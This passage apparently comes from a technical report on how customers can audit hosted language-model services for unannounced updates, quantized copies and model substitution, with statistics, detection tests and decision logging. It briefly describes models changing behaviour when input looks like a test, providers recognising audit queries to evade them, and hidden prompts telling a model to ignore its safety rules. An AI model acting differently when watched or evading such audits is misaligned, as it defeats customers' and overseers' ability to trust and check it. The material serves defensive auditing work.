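Accidental changes are also harder for a version promise to address than deliberate ones. A provider can promise to announce planned changes, but it cannot announce a fault it has not noticed. The most it can promise is to report the fault afterwards and tell customers which of their requests were involved. None of the notice periods above covers this, because they all concern retirement.

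### Why providers change services at short notice

Capacity is the reason providers give most openly for retiring or restricting models. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces customers to migrate and cuts researchers off from models they are studying. When Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026, it said this would help maintain enough capacity for old and new applications. Cost is probably part of the same problem, since a host must reserve expensive chips for every model it keeps available, even one with few users.

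OpenAI also said, in an email to customers reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, that it was retiring a group of older models to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model. Its exception for safety and compliance is easier to defend. If somebody discovers that a model will give out instructions for a weapon, OpenAI can hardly leave it running for six months while customers test a replacement.

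These reasons can justify a fast change, but not leaving customers uninformed. A provider that has to fix a filter within an hour can still tell customers the next day when it made the change and which model IDs were affected. That notice would come too late to prevent a bad assessment on 3 March, but the agency would know which files to review.

Providers have a better reason for secrecy when they suspect the customer. A company that is using Claude's answers to copy it could change its methods as soon as it learned that a safeguard had detected it, which may be why Anthropic originally hid the Fable 5 safeguards. But a hidden safeguard also harms honest customers it flags by mistake, because they have no reason to distrust the altered answers.

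## What periodic benchmark checks can detect

Providers' promises about model versions don't cover every part of the service, so a careful customer will also test it. Published test results are a poor substitute for the customer's own tests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers, none of which let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one used in the provider's published safety tests.

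The benefits agency has already tested its model on old claims. To turn that test into a regular check, it would:

1. Choose a set of old claims whose correct outcome is known, and keep the set private.
2. Fix the model name, the prompt, the settings and the way its software reads a recommendation out of the answer.
3. Run the set several times and record the results as a baseline.
4. Decide how large a fall in the score will raise an alarm.
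5. Repeat the run on a schedule, through the same account and route as live claims.

The fourth step has to come before any later results, because it is easy to explain away a fall in the score after seeing it. The baseline needs several runs to show how much the score moves when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this comparison of a model with itself a null test. If another AI model grades the answers, the agency also has to keep that grader fixed, because an unannounced change to it could look like a change in the model under test.

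### How many questions a check needs

Suppose the set contains 500 claims and the model gets 80% of them right. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from its long-run average, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 2.5 points. To be significant at the 5% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 of these standard errors, or about 5 points. An unchanged model would produce a gap that large in one comparison out of 20.

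This alarm would miss a real 5-point fall about half the time, since the measured fall is as likely to come out below 5 points as above. It would catch a real 2-point fall only about 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching a fall from 80% to 78%, the agency would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.78 \times 0.22)}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}500$$

questions in each run. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. Few agencies have 6,500 old claims with an agreed correct answer, yet a 2-point fall matters. If the agency assesses 50,000 claims a year, it means 1,000 more wrong recommendations.

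A check that finds no change is therefore weak evidence that the model stayed the same. If two runs of 500 questions gave identical scores, the true difference could still be nearly 5 points in either direction. Kaplan recommends reporting this margin whenever a test finds no change.

### Comparing answers one by one

The calculation above treats each run as a fresh random sample of claims. In practice the agency sends the same claims every time. Some are easy and some are hard, but that affects both runs equally, so it cancels out when the agency compares the answers claim by claim. Only the claims whose result changed matter. Let $b$ be the share that went from right to wrong and $c$ the share that went from wrong to right. The score falls by $b - c$, and the number of questions needed is

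$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[(b + c) - (b - c)^2\right]}{(b - c)^2}$$

If 4% of answers get worse and 2% get better, the agency needs about 1,170 questions to detect the 2-point fall, instead of 6,500. The size of this reduction depends on how consistent the model's answers are between runs. If the answers in the two runs were unrelated, about a third of the results would change and the formula would give 6,500 again.

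Suppose the agency tests only 500 claims and 30 results change. It can treat this as significant if at least 21 of the 30 changed in the same direction, a net change of 12 claims, or 2.4 points. When the agency compared only the two averages, the threshold for the same 500 claims was 5 points.

Reworded claims add less information to the set than their number suggests, because answers to different wordings of a question tend to be right or wrong together. Kaplan wrote six versions of most test questions and therefore counted each group of six as one question in the statistics.

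### The test set and next month's claims

The agency may want to know whether the model has changed on these 500 claims, or how well it will do on claims it has not seen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two in NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 report on the statistics of AI testing. *New Report*, NIST's summary of that document, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different choice of questions would have given a different score.

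Suppose, for example, that the model always gets 380 of the 500 claims right, always gets 80 wrong, and is right half the time on each of the other 40. Its average score is 80%. On this fixed set, only the results for those 40 claims vary, so the standard error of one run is about 0.6 points. The standard error for the wider population of claims is 1.8 points. Asking every question five times lowers the first figure to 0.3 points but the second only to 1.7. Repetition therefore helps the agency notice a change, but the agency needs more claims to estimate how the model will treat future ones.

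Two tests with the same average score can also differ in how well they reveal a change. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were fairly consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on word problems about small tables, but less so on questions about whether an argument was logically valid. A change of a given size would therefore be easier to notice on the table problems.

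### False alarms and the schedule

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm once in 20 checks on average. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%, over a year of monthly checks and 93% over a year of weekly ones. Checks that share a baseline are not fully independent, because an unusually high baseline score tends to make every later score look like a fall. This is another reason to average several baseline runs.

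The agency could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% by 12. This keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but it raises the threshold for a difference between two averages on 500 questions from 5 points to about 7. The agency will usually do better to rerun the test immediately after a first alarm, partly on claims it has held in reserve, because a lasting change will still be there and a chance fall will probably not repeat.

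No official rule sets the threshold or the schedule. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of officials and outside experts, collected at three workshops. It lists performance baselines and thresholds as a gap and the timing of checks as an open question.

A planned change should trigger an extra check. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that run a customer's tests on a new version and block the version if it fails. This works if the customer decides when to switch. When Google redirects an old name to a new model, the agency can only test the new model under its own name before the redirect, or stop sending claims until it has tested the model.

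### What to keep from each run

NIST's advice on running benchmarks is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public version of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. There is no sign of a final version as of December. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Best Practice* (2026), still linked to the initial draft. (The network's members are nine countries, including the US and UK, and the European Union.)

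Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft advises evaluators to quantify the uncertainty in their results, consider publishing the result for each question as well as the average, and qualify their claims. The agency needs the results for each question to compare runs claim by claim. The International Network advises also keeping the full inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the version of the test code. With those records, an auditor could repeat the agency's comparison in September without having to trust its summary.

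The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They point out that, of two models with equal accuracy, one might fail on the same recognisable tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run. If the agency's model always fails on claims involving several conditions, staff can handle those claims themselves. They can't do this if the errors affect different claims in each run.

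### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known comparison of a hosted model with an earlier version is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), though the models it covers are now old. The researchers sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version of GPT-4 mostly skipped it, and GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

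Ordinary variation cannot explain changes of this size. Kaplan notes that when Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the same version again, 2.8% of its answers differed in one case and 7.0% in another. On a second mathematics test, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June.

Critics objected that some of the measured declines reflected the format of the answers rather than the model's ability. The code-writing test is clearly open to this objection, because an answer passed only if it ran exactly as the model returned it. A correct program with formatting marks around it would fail, and Chen and colleagues did find more formatting mistakes in June. Format could also make a model appear to improve. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" and then reason correctly that the number was prime, but the test counted the "No" as its answer.

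This criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable. It matters less to a customer whose software depends on the output format, because the format change would have broken that software whether or not the model had become less capable. The agency should score format and correctness separately, so that it can tell a correct recommendation in the wrong place from an incorrect one.

The prime-number test also shows that a model's score can depend heavily on the mix of questions. GPT-4's June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it would have scored nearly 100% on a test containing only composite numbers. Similarly, if the agency's test set consisted mostly of claims that should be refused, a model that had started refusing almost every claim would do well on it.

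Chen and colleagues knew which version they were testing because OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots. They measured how much two versions could differ, which is easier than noticing an unannounced change.

### Unannounced changes in hosted models

Later studies have looked for changes in models whose names stayed the same. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

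*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) covers far more services, with 189 hosted endpoints from 10 providers sampled every hour for over four months. It concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive in both open-weight and closed models. The 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks had nine detected changes, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a model that an agency tested once a year would typically change twice between tests.

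The study detected these changes by comparing the probabilities that services report for single tokens, one of several methods that compare distributions of outputs instead of scores. On models containing known small changes, this method had an AUC of 0.915 and a benchmark-style check had 0.878, a gap small enough to be chance. But sampling every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $332 a year for the benchmark check and 14 cents for the probability method. Many services do not report token probabilities, however, and the agency could not tell from a shift in them whether the model now decides claims worse, so it would still need its test claims.

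### Changes that a check can miss

A monthly check covers perhaps an hour of service. A fault that lasts a week has about a one in four chance of overlapping with a check. Even then, it may affect too few requests to change the score noticeably. Suppose the usual model is right 80% of the time, but 2% of requests go to a weaker model that is right 60% of the time. The average score falls to 79.6%, and detecting that drop reliably by comparing averages would take about 158,000 questions per run.

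A change can also fall outside the tested tasks, or affect only a few of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour in models before and after further training. Two of the seven shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change. Likewise, the agency's average could stay steady while the model became harsher on claims about mental illness. Separate scores for each type of claim would help, but each score would be based on fewer claims, and every extra score adds another chance of a false alarm.

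Some changes leave the average alone because they cancel out. If 25 of the 500 claims go from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, accuracy stays at 80%, yet one claimant in ten gets a different recommendation. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring this directly, as the probability that two successive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

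Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as approving a claim, refusing it or passing it to a person. The agency would have to compare $D$ with its value for two runs of an unchanged model, which is 4% in the earlier example with 40 uncertain claims. *RADE* also points out that $D$ does not measure changes in content that leave the outcome the same. For example, a refusal that used to cite a gap in the medical evidence might now cite something irrelevant.

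Finally, the service may treat test questions differently from real ones. A model can change its behaviour when the input suggests a test, as the International Network warns, and may do so without mentioning it. A provider could also tune its service to questions it recognises. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or keeping them from the provider, but accept that this only reduces the problem. Keeping them secret is difficult with a hosted model, because the provider receives the whole test set on the first run. The agency can make its test claims look like live ones and mix them into ordinary traffic. Replacing some of them each month would also help, but the agency would have no earlier answers to compare one by one for the new claims.

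The provider's terms may also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restricted benchmarking. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI bar competing uses in language broad enough to include it. An agency checking its own benefits system is unlikely to count as a competitor, but it would be safer with an explicit right to test in its contract.

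### From a changed score to a cause

If the score falls and the lower score recurs when the test is repeated, the agency has good evidence that the service's behaviour changed, but not that the weights did. The cause could be a change to any other part of the served configuration, or a mistake in the agency's own test code.

A model's weights can also change without changing its benchmark score. Kaplan trained versions of a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, versions trained on up to three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently in the tests from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same versions became steadily worse as the harmful share grew, which revealed the effect of weight changes that the tests with reasoning had missed. The agency should therefore test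 with the reasoning setting it uses for live claims, and test again if that setting changes.

Suppose the agency had run its checks on 1 March and 1 April, and both scores matched the baseline. The auditor would have some reason to think the service still behaved much as it had in the approval tests, at least on claims like those in the test set. If the April score had fallen, the agency would have reason to review every claim it assessed after 1 March, including the one it refused on 3 March, because it could not tell from the scores whether the change came before or after that assessment.

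## Statistical tests for model substitution

A benchmark check only marks each answer right or wrong. Two models could both get 80% of the agency's test claims right while giving differently worded reasons and failing on different claims. Statistical tests for substitution compare the answers themselves, so they can detect such differences.

A statistical test for model substitution compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights on the tester's own machine. The tester has to decide whether both sets come from the same distribution, which statisticians call the two-sample problem. Matching answers one by one does not work, even with sampling switched off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 requests to commercial services and to their own copies of two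 open-weight models, and the services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly.

The test's power is the chance that it raises an alarm when the two distributions differ. The false-alarm rate is usually 5%, as in the benchmark checks.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

If the service runs the reference model, its answers should resemble the reference's answers as closely as those resemble one another. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures any shortfall. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, define it as

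$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,w)]$$

Here $P$ is the reference's distribution of answers and $Q$ the service's, $y$ and $y'$ are two reference answers to one prompt, $w$ and $w'$ are two service answers to it, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The function $k$, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues use a simple string kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

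$$k(y,w) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = w_i\}$$

Suppose two reference answers agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, as do two service answers, but a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 10. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. For an unchanged model it would be close to 0.

To find out whether an MMD of 4 is large, the tester shuffles all the answers together, splits them into two new groups and computes the MMD again. Repeating this many times shows how large the MMD tends to be by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as high as the original, the test reports a difference.

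This kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. For example, the MMD is zero between a model that answers "evidence complete" half the time and "form missing" the other half, and a model that divides its answers equally between "evidence missing" and "form complete". A kernel that counted only identical answers would avoid this problem, but a small sample of long answers may contain no identical pairs.

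### Eleven of 31 Llama services

Gao and colleagues took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and collected 10 continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long, at a temperature of 1. They first tested known alterations to five open-weight models, including quantized copies and versions that added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test had a median power of 77.4%, but it was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

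It also detected more than half the time that a Llama model had been fine-tuned with a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code, which has little to do with continuing a Wikipedia article. The agency's test prompts would therefore not have to be about disability claims to reveal a change in the weights.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. A service passed if its outputs matched those of Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed. Auditing one service on any one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

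Every Llama service at Perplexity failed. One was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. But this does not mean that Perplexity had swapped the model. Its answers seemed less varied than the reference's, which different sampling settings could also explain. Passing is ambiguous too. Together AI passed every test although it had disclosed that it used quantization, perhaps on other services. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

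The distance from the reference is also a weak indicator of quality. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much the hosts' accuracy differed.

### Quantized copies

Quantization is probably the most tempting substitution, and later studies found it harder to detect than Gao and colleagues had. When Cai and colleagues used MMD to compare three smaller models with quantized copies, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than chance. The reason for the disagreement is unclear.

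Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model. Similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier work, but these identified the 8-bit copies between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the models what they were did not help either, because their answers gave the family or developer but rarely the size or precision, and a system prompt could often make them give a false name.

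Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tried to get more out of each request by using the reference model's weights. Their test works as follows:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the reference model.
3. Score every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. The reference model ranks all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used.
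4. For each prompt, find where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
5. Check whether the fractions are evenly spread.

If the service runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the others. A model that picks unlikely tokens more often will have too many fractions near 1. If $n$ fractions were perfectly evenly spread, they would lie at the points $u_i = (i - 0.5)/n$. The test sorts the actual fractions from lowest to highest, calls them $r_i$, and adds up the squared gaps, plus a small constant that depends only on $n$:

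$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - u_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Zhu and colleagues measured power at every level of substitution, from none of the requests to all of them, and took the average. For 4-bit copies of three models, their test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for MMD with the same number of requests. For 8-bit copies of the same models, neither test exceeded 0.16, so an agency can't rely on either to detect 8-bit serving.

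The rank test did much better with hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, averaging at least 0.85.

On Hugging Face's live service, MMD flagged a Mistral model in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged the model in only 21% of trials. The rank test had flagged it in 19%.

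### Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting

All these tests compare free text, which varies with the system prompt, the temperature and the serving software. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for questions whose answers hardly depend on these factors. Most models answer questions about well-known facts the same way, and a model's answers about the most obscure facts are only guesses. The useful questions are about facts between these extremes, which one model answers the same way every time but other models often answer differently. The answer does not have to be correct, because a consistent mistake identifies the model just as well.

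The tester asks the official service to propose obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and keeps those on which its answers agree under varied settings. The tester then asks the official service the same questions again to measure how often it contradicts its stored answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 4.3% of 681 questions. To be cautious, the tester assumes the highest rate reasonably consistent with that result, about 6.4%. A suspect service would raise an alarm if it disagreed with the stored answers on at least roughly 8% of the questions.

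Fang and colleagues tried this test on 16 commercial models. The test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier, and it raised no alarm in 16 controls that compared a model with itself. With so few controls, a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising no alarms. In September 2026 another 28 controls, mostly on newer models or new sets of questions, also produced no alarms, which lowers that 17% figure to about 7%.

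The method is weaker when the replacement is a better model, since a better model knows most of what the weaker one knows. It missed 13 of 85 such upgrades. It also flagged none of nine services running quantized copies, some at 4 bits. Fang and colleagues count this as a strength, because they want to catch resellers who swap models without accusing honest hosts. For the agency it is a limitation, because many decisions changed in Zhang and Chu's 8-bit experiment. Knowledge-boundary questions can show that another model has replaced X, but not that the host runs X at the precision the agency tested.

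Fang and colleagues also compared the methods under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and retrieved documents. Their own method detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 controls. MMD also detected all 60 but raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 controls. Whether those alarms were false depends on which changes the customer wants to detect. The agency would want to know about a new system prompt even if the weights were the same.

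### Tests that use token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the answer. These contain far more information than the single token that the service happened to pick. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the source of the hourly monitoring figures given earlier, describes a test that sends only the letter "x" and requests one token. It repeats this 10 times on each of two occasions and averages the logarithm of each token's probability. The test statistic is the average gap between the two occasions:

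$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_t - \bar{b}_t\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_t$ and $\bar{b}_t$ are the averages for token $t$ and $m$ is the number of tokens seen. Shuffling the measurements shows how large $S$ can get by chance, as with MMD.

The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas MMD did so only when half were removed. On a set of small changes, the test's AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for MMD.

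The test is so sensitive that new chips or serving software can also trigger it, and the result doesn't distinguish these changes from new weights. Many customers can't use the test because it needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the providers that did not return them in March 2025.

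*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's output text. It searches for prompts on which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can then change which token it usually outputs, and a customer can see this in the text. The method performed about as well as tests that use probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the best other text-only tests. The researchers also ran it on 131 commercial services from 34 providers.

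### When only some requests go to another model

A host does not have to replace a model completely. Suppose it sends a fraction $e$ of requests to a substitute with distribution $R$ and the rest to the proper model. The service's answers then come from the mixture

$$Q = (1-e)P + eR$$

MMD is a squared distance between two averages. With the string kernel, each average records how often every token appears at every position. Mixing moves the service's average only a fraction $e$ of the way from $P$ towards $R$. The distance therefore shrinks by the factor $e$, and the MMD, as its square, by $e^2$:

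$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = e^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,R)$$

When $P$ and $Q$ are close, the chance variation in the estimate is roughly proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers. The number of answers needed to detect the real difference therefore grows as $1/e^2$, where $e$ is the share of requests sent to another model. If 250 answers are enough to detect a complete substitution, the tester needs about 25,000 when 10% of requests go to another model and 625,000 when 2% do.

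Cai and colleagues found that when an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied 20% of the answers, MMD's power to detect the substitution fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Fewer requests are enough if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the proper model almost never gives, because one such answer is then strong evidence. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call these answers tells. If a fraction $q$ of the substitute's answers are tells, the number of requests needed to see at least one, with a chance $\delta$ of missing them all, is

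$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{e\,q}$$

With $e = 0.1$, $q = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 60 requests. At $e = 0.01$ it gives 600, so the number grows as $1/e$ instead of $1/e^2$. However, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% over 60 requests requires the proper model to produce a tell in fewer than 1 in 1,200 answers.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin distinguish models by asking them for random digits and strings, since models are bad at producing random output and each is biased in its own way. With a fixed limit on false alarms, a version of their test detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, using 80 requests. That average covers 218 of 272 model pairs and excludes the hardest, which included close relatives such as two Qwen3 models. Fang and colleagues simulated partial substitution using stored answers, with every question asked twice. To reach 95% power, their test needed the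 substitute to handle between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair.

These methods would probably not detect a fallback that affects 2% of the agency's claims. Sending more requests might not help, because all the calculations assume that the host chooses which requests to divert at random. If a filter diverts only files that describe self-harm, a request for random digits will always reach the proper model. The agency would have to include files that describe self-harm among its test prompts.

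### Resellers that misstate the model

The clearest evidence of substitution comes from resellers, which sell access to other companies' models, often more cheaply or in countries where the developer does not operate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services used to produce results in 187 academic papers. They chose three popular ones and examined 24 combinations of reseller and model.

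A fingerprinting program sent each service a few set questions and found the known model whose answers were most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, this was not the advertised model. The answers from two resellers' GPT-5 were most similar to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, so error alone is very unlikely to explain 11 mismatches.

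But some of the mismatches are odd as evidence of fraud. One reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from two resellers matched the newer 2.5 Flash. A reseller cutting costs would have little reason to supply a bigger model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match with another model as support for substitution, not proof of it or of the reseller's intent.

The most worrying case for an agency is Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through each reseller. Yet the fingerprint matched the advertised model at all three. A service can therefore pass an identity test while giving far worse answers, and the study does not establish why that happened here.

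Fang and colleagues surveyed eleven reselling platforms and flagged 12 of 42 services. Ten of the 12 were selling Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the survey. Seven platforms sold Opus at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on only one. That pattern fits cost-cutting better than random faults.

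These rates apply to small groups of mostly unofficial sellers and don't carry over to an agency that buys from a developer or a large cloud company. But even legitimate hosts differ. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared one open-weight model across several providers on OpenRouter and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, which they attribute to differences in quantization and low-level software.

### What each test needs

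| Test | Reference | Answers from the service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | Weights, an official service or earlier output | 250 | Small differences in format or settings can set it off |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | 100 | Works only for open-weight models |
| Knowledge-boundary questions (Fang and colleagues) | An official service | About 100 to 700 short answers | Tolerates quantized copies |
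| Random strings (Zhang, Zhang and Qin) | An official service | About 80 | Close relatives look alike |
| Token probabilities (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) | Earlier output with probabilities | 10 single tokens | Many services do not return probabilities |

For a closed model, a customer of a reseller can use the developer's own service as the reference. The agency can do the same if it uses the model through a cloud platform. If it buys directly from the developer, the developer's service is the one it wants to test, so its only reference is usually that service's earlier output.

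Comparison with earlier output can reveal a change but not a substitution that was there from the start. If the provider was already serving a cheaper model when the agency ran its approval tests, later comparisons would show a match. The agency also needs to have collected repeated answers to the same prompts before any change, because a file of ordinary assessments, with one answer to each claim, does not show how much the answers to a single claim vary. For MMD, the agency could have sent 25 prompts 10 times each during the approval tests and kept all 250 answers.

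Fang and colleagues show that old answers can be useful for detecting changes in a model. In September 2026, they retested 11 models against answers they had collected about six months earlier. Ten still matched. The eleventh, GLM-5, contradicted its stored answers on 16.5% of questions, up from 4.2%.

### Providers that recognise a test

A provider that can recognise test queries can answer them with the proper model and everything else with a cheaper one. This defeats any test whose prompts stand out, such as well-known benchmarks, direct questions about the model's identity and requests for random digits. Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk by using real users' questions and sending each only once. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each reference model and can rephrase them as ordinary queries.

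Neither precaution is guaranteed to work. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a provider that knew how it worked, and Fang and colleagues say theirs offers no security against a provider that recognises every question. Cai and colleagues conclude that no method based only on a service's outputs is reliable against a determined provider, and recommend attested hardware as the stronger alternative. These limits matter less if the agency is mainly worried about faults and unannounced updates, since a provider that is not trying to hide anything has no reason to treat test queries differently.

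### Reading a positive or negative result

A positive result is evidence that the service and the reference answer the test prompts differently. It does not show that the service has become worse and, like a changed benchmark score, it does not identify the cause. These tests check whether two distributions are exactly equal, not whether they are close enough, so with enough answers they can detect differences too small to matter. After a positive result, the agency should rerun its test claims to see whether the recommendations have changed, and ask the provider what happened.

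The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common substitution is. In the trial by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues with known models, MMD flagged 4.67% of honest services and missed 18.67% of substitutions. If 100 of 1,000 services substituted their models, the test would flag about 81 of them and 42 of the 900 honest services, so about a third of its alarms would be false. Repeating the test with fresh prompts would remove many of these false alarms.

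With the same figures, a service that passes has about a 2% chance of using a substitute model, down from 10%. This holds only for the kinds of substitution in the trial, which replaced the model on every request. A pass does not exclude an 8-bit copy, a small share of diverted requests, or a change made the following week. If the agency had run a test on 3 March and the service had passed, the agency could tell the auditor that the service probably had not replaced the model outright that day, but not which weights had assessed this claim.

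## Recording the model path for each decision

The tests in the last two sections measure how a service answers many requests, but the auditor is asking about a single assessment. The agency can keep evidence about that assessment if its software logs the details of every request at the time. Each log entry, called a model-path record, contains the request's model path, what the agency sent, what it got back and who acted on the answer.

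The agency can verify which model name it requested, because its own software wrote the request. But it relies on the provider's response for the name of the model that answered. The record has to keep these two kinds of information separate, or someone reading it in September will mistake the provider's claim for something the agency checked.

### A full record of the refusal

In the example, the agency kept only a model name, a date and the text of the assessment. The table shows what it could have kept. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened to their first and last characters.

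| Field | Entry for 3 March | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent, answer received | 10:42:07 and 10:42:31 UTC | Observed |
| Model name requested | example-model-2025-11-12 | Observed |
| Model name returned | example-model-2025-11-12 | Reported |
| Provider's request number | 7f3a-0c21 | Reported |
| Host | The provider's own service, through the agency's main account | Observed |
| Region | Northern data centre | Reported |
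| Routing choice and reason | Standard route, no reason given | Reported |
| Fallback calls | None | Reported |
| Agency's system prompt | Version 14, hash 51be…90d2 | Observed |
| Provider's system prompt and filters | Unknown | Provider does not report them |
| Sampling settings sent | At most 2,000 tokens, temperature left at the default | Observed |
| Sampling settings applied | Unknown | Provider does not report them |
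| Documents retrieved | Agency guidance on qualifying periods, version 6, hash 08aa…6c1f | Observed |
| Hash of the full input | 9c41…e07b | Observed |
| Hash of the full output | d2f8…413a | Observed |
| Recommendation | Refuse: medical evidence does not cover the whole qualifying period | Observed |
| Action | Official 382 opened the assessment at 13:58 and signed the refusal at 14:05 | Observed |

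The observed fields cover what went into the service, what came out and what the agency did next. Everything between the input and the output is either reported or unknown, including the answer to the auditor's question.

The software should write "unknown" where the provider reports nothing, because an empty field could also mean that the agency's own software failed to save a value. The software should also save the settings it sent separately from the settings the service applied, since some services accept a temperature setting and then ignore it.

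The record includes the guidance document because a change in the guidance, like a change in the weights, could affect a decision. If the agency ran its approval tests with version 5 of the guidance and the model received version 6 on 3 March, the new wording might explain the refusal even if the model had not changed.

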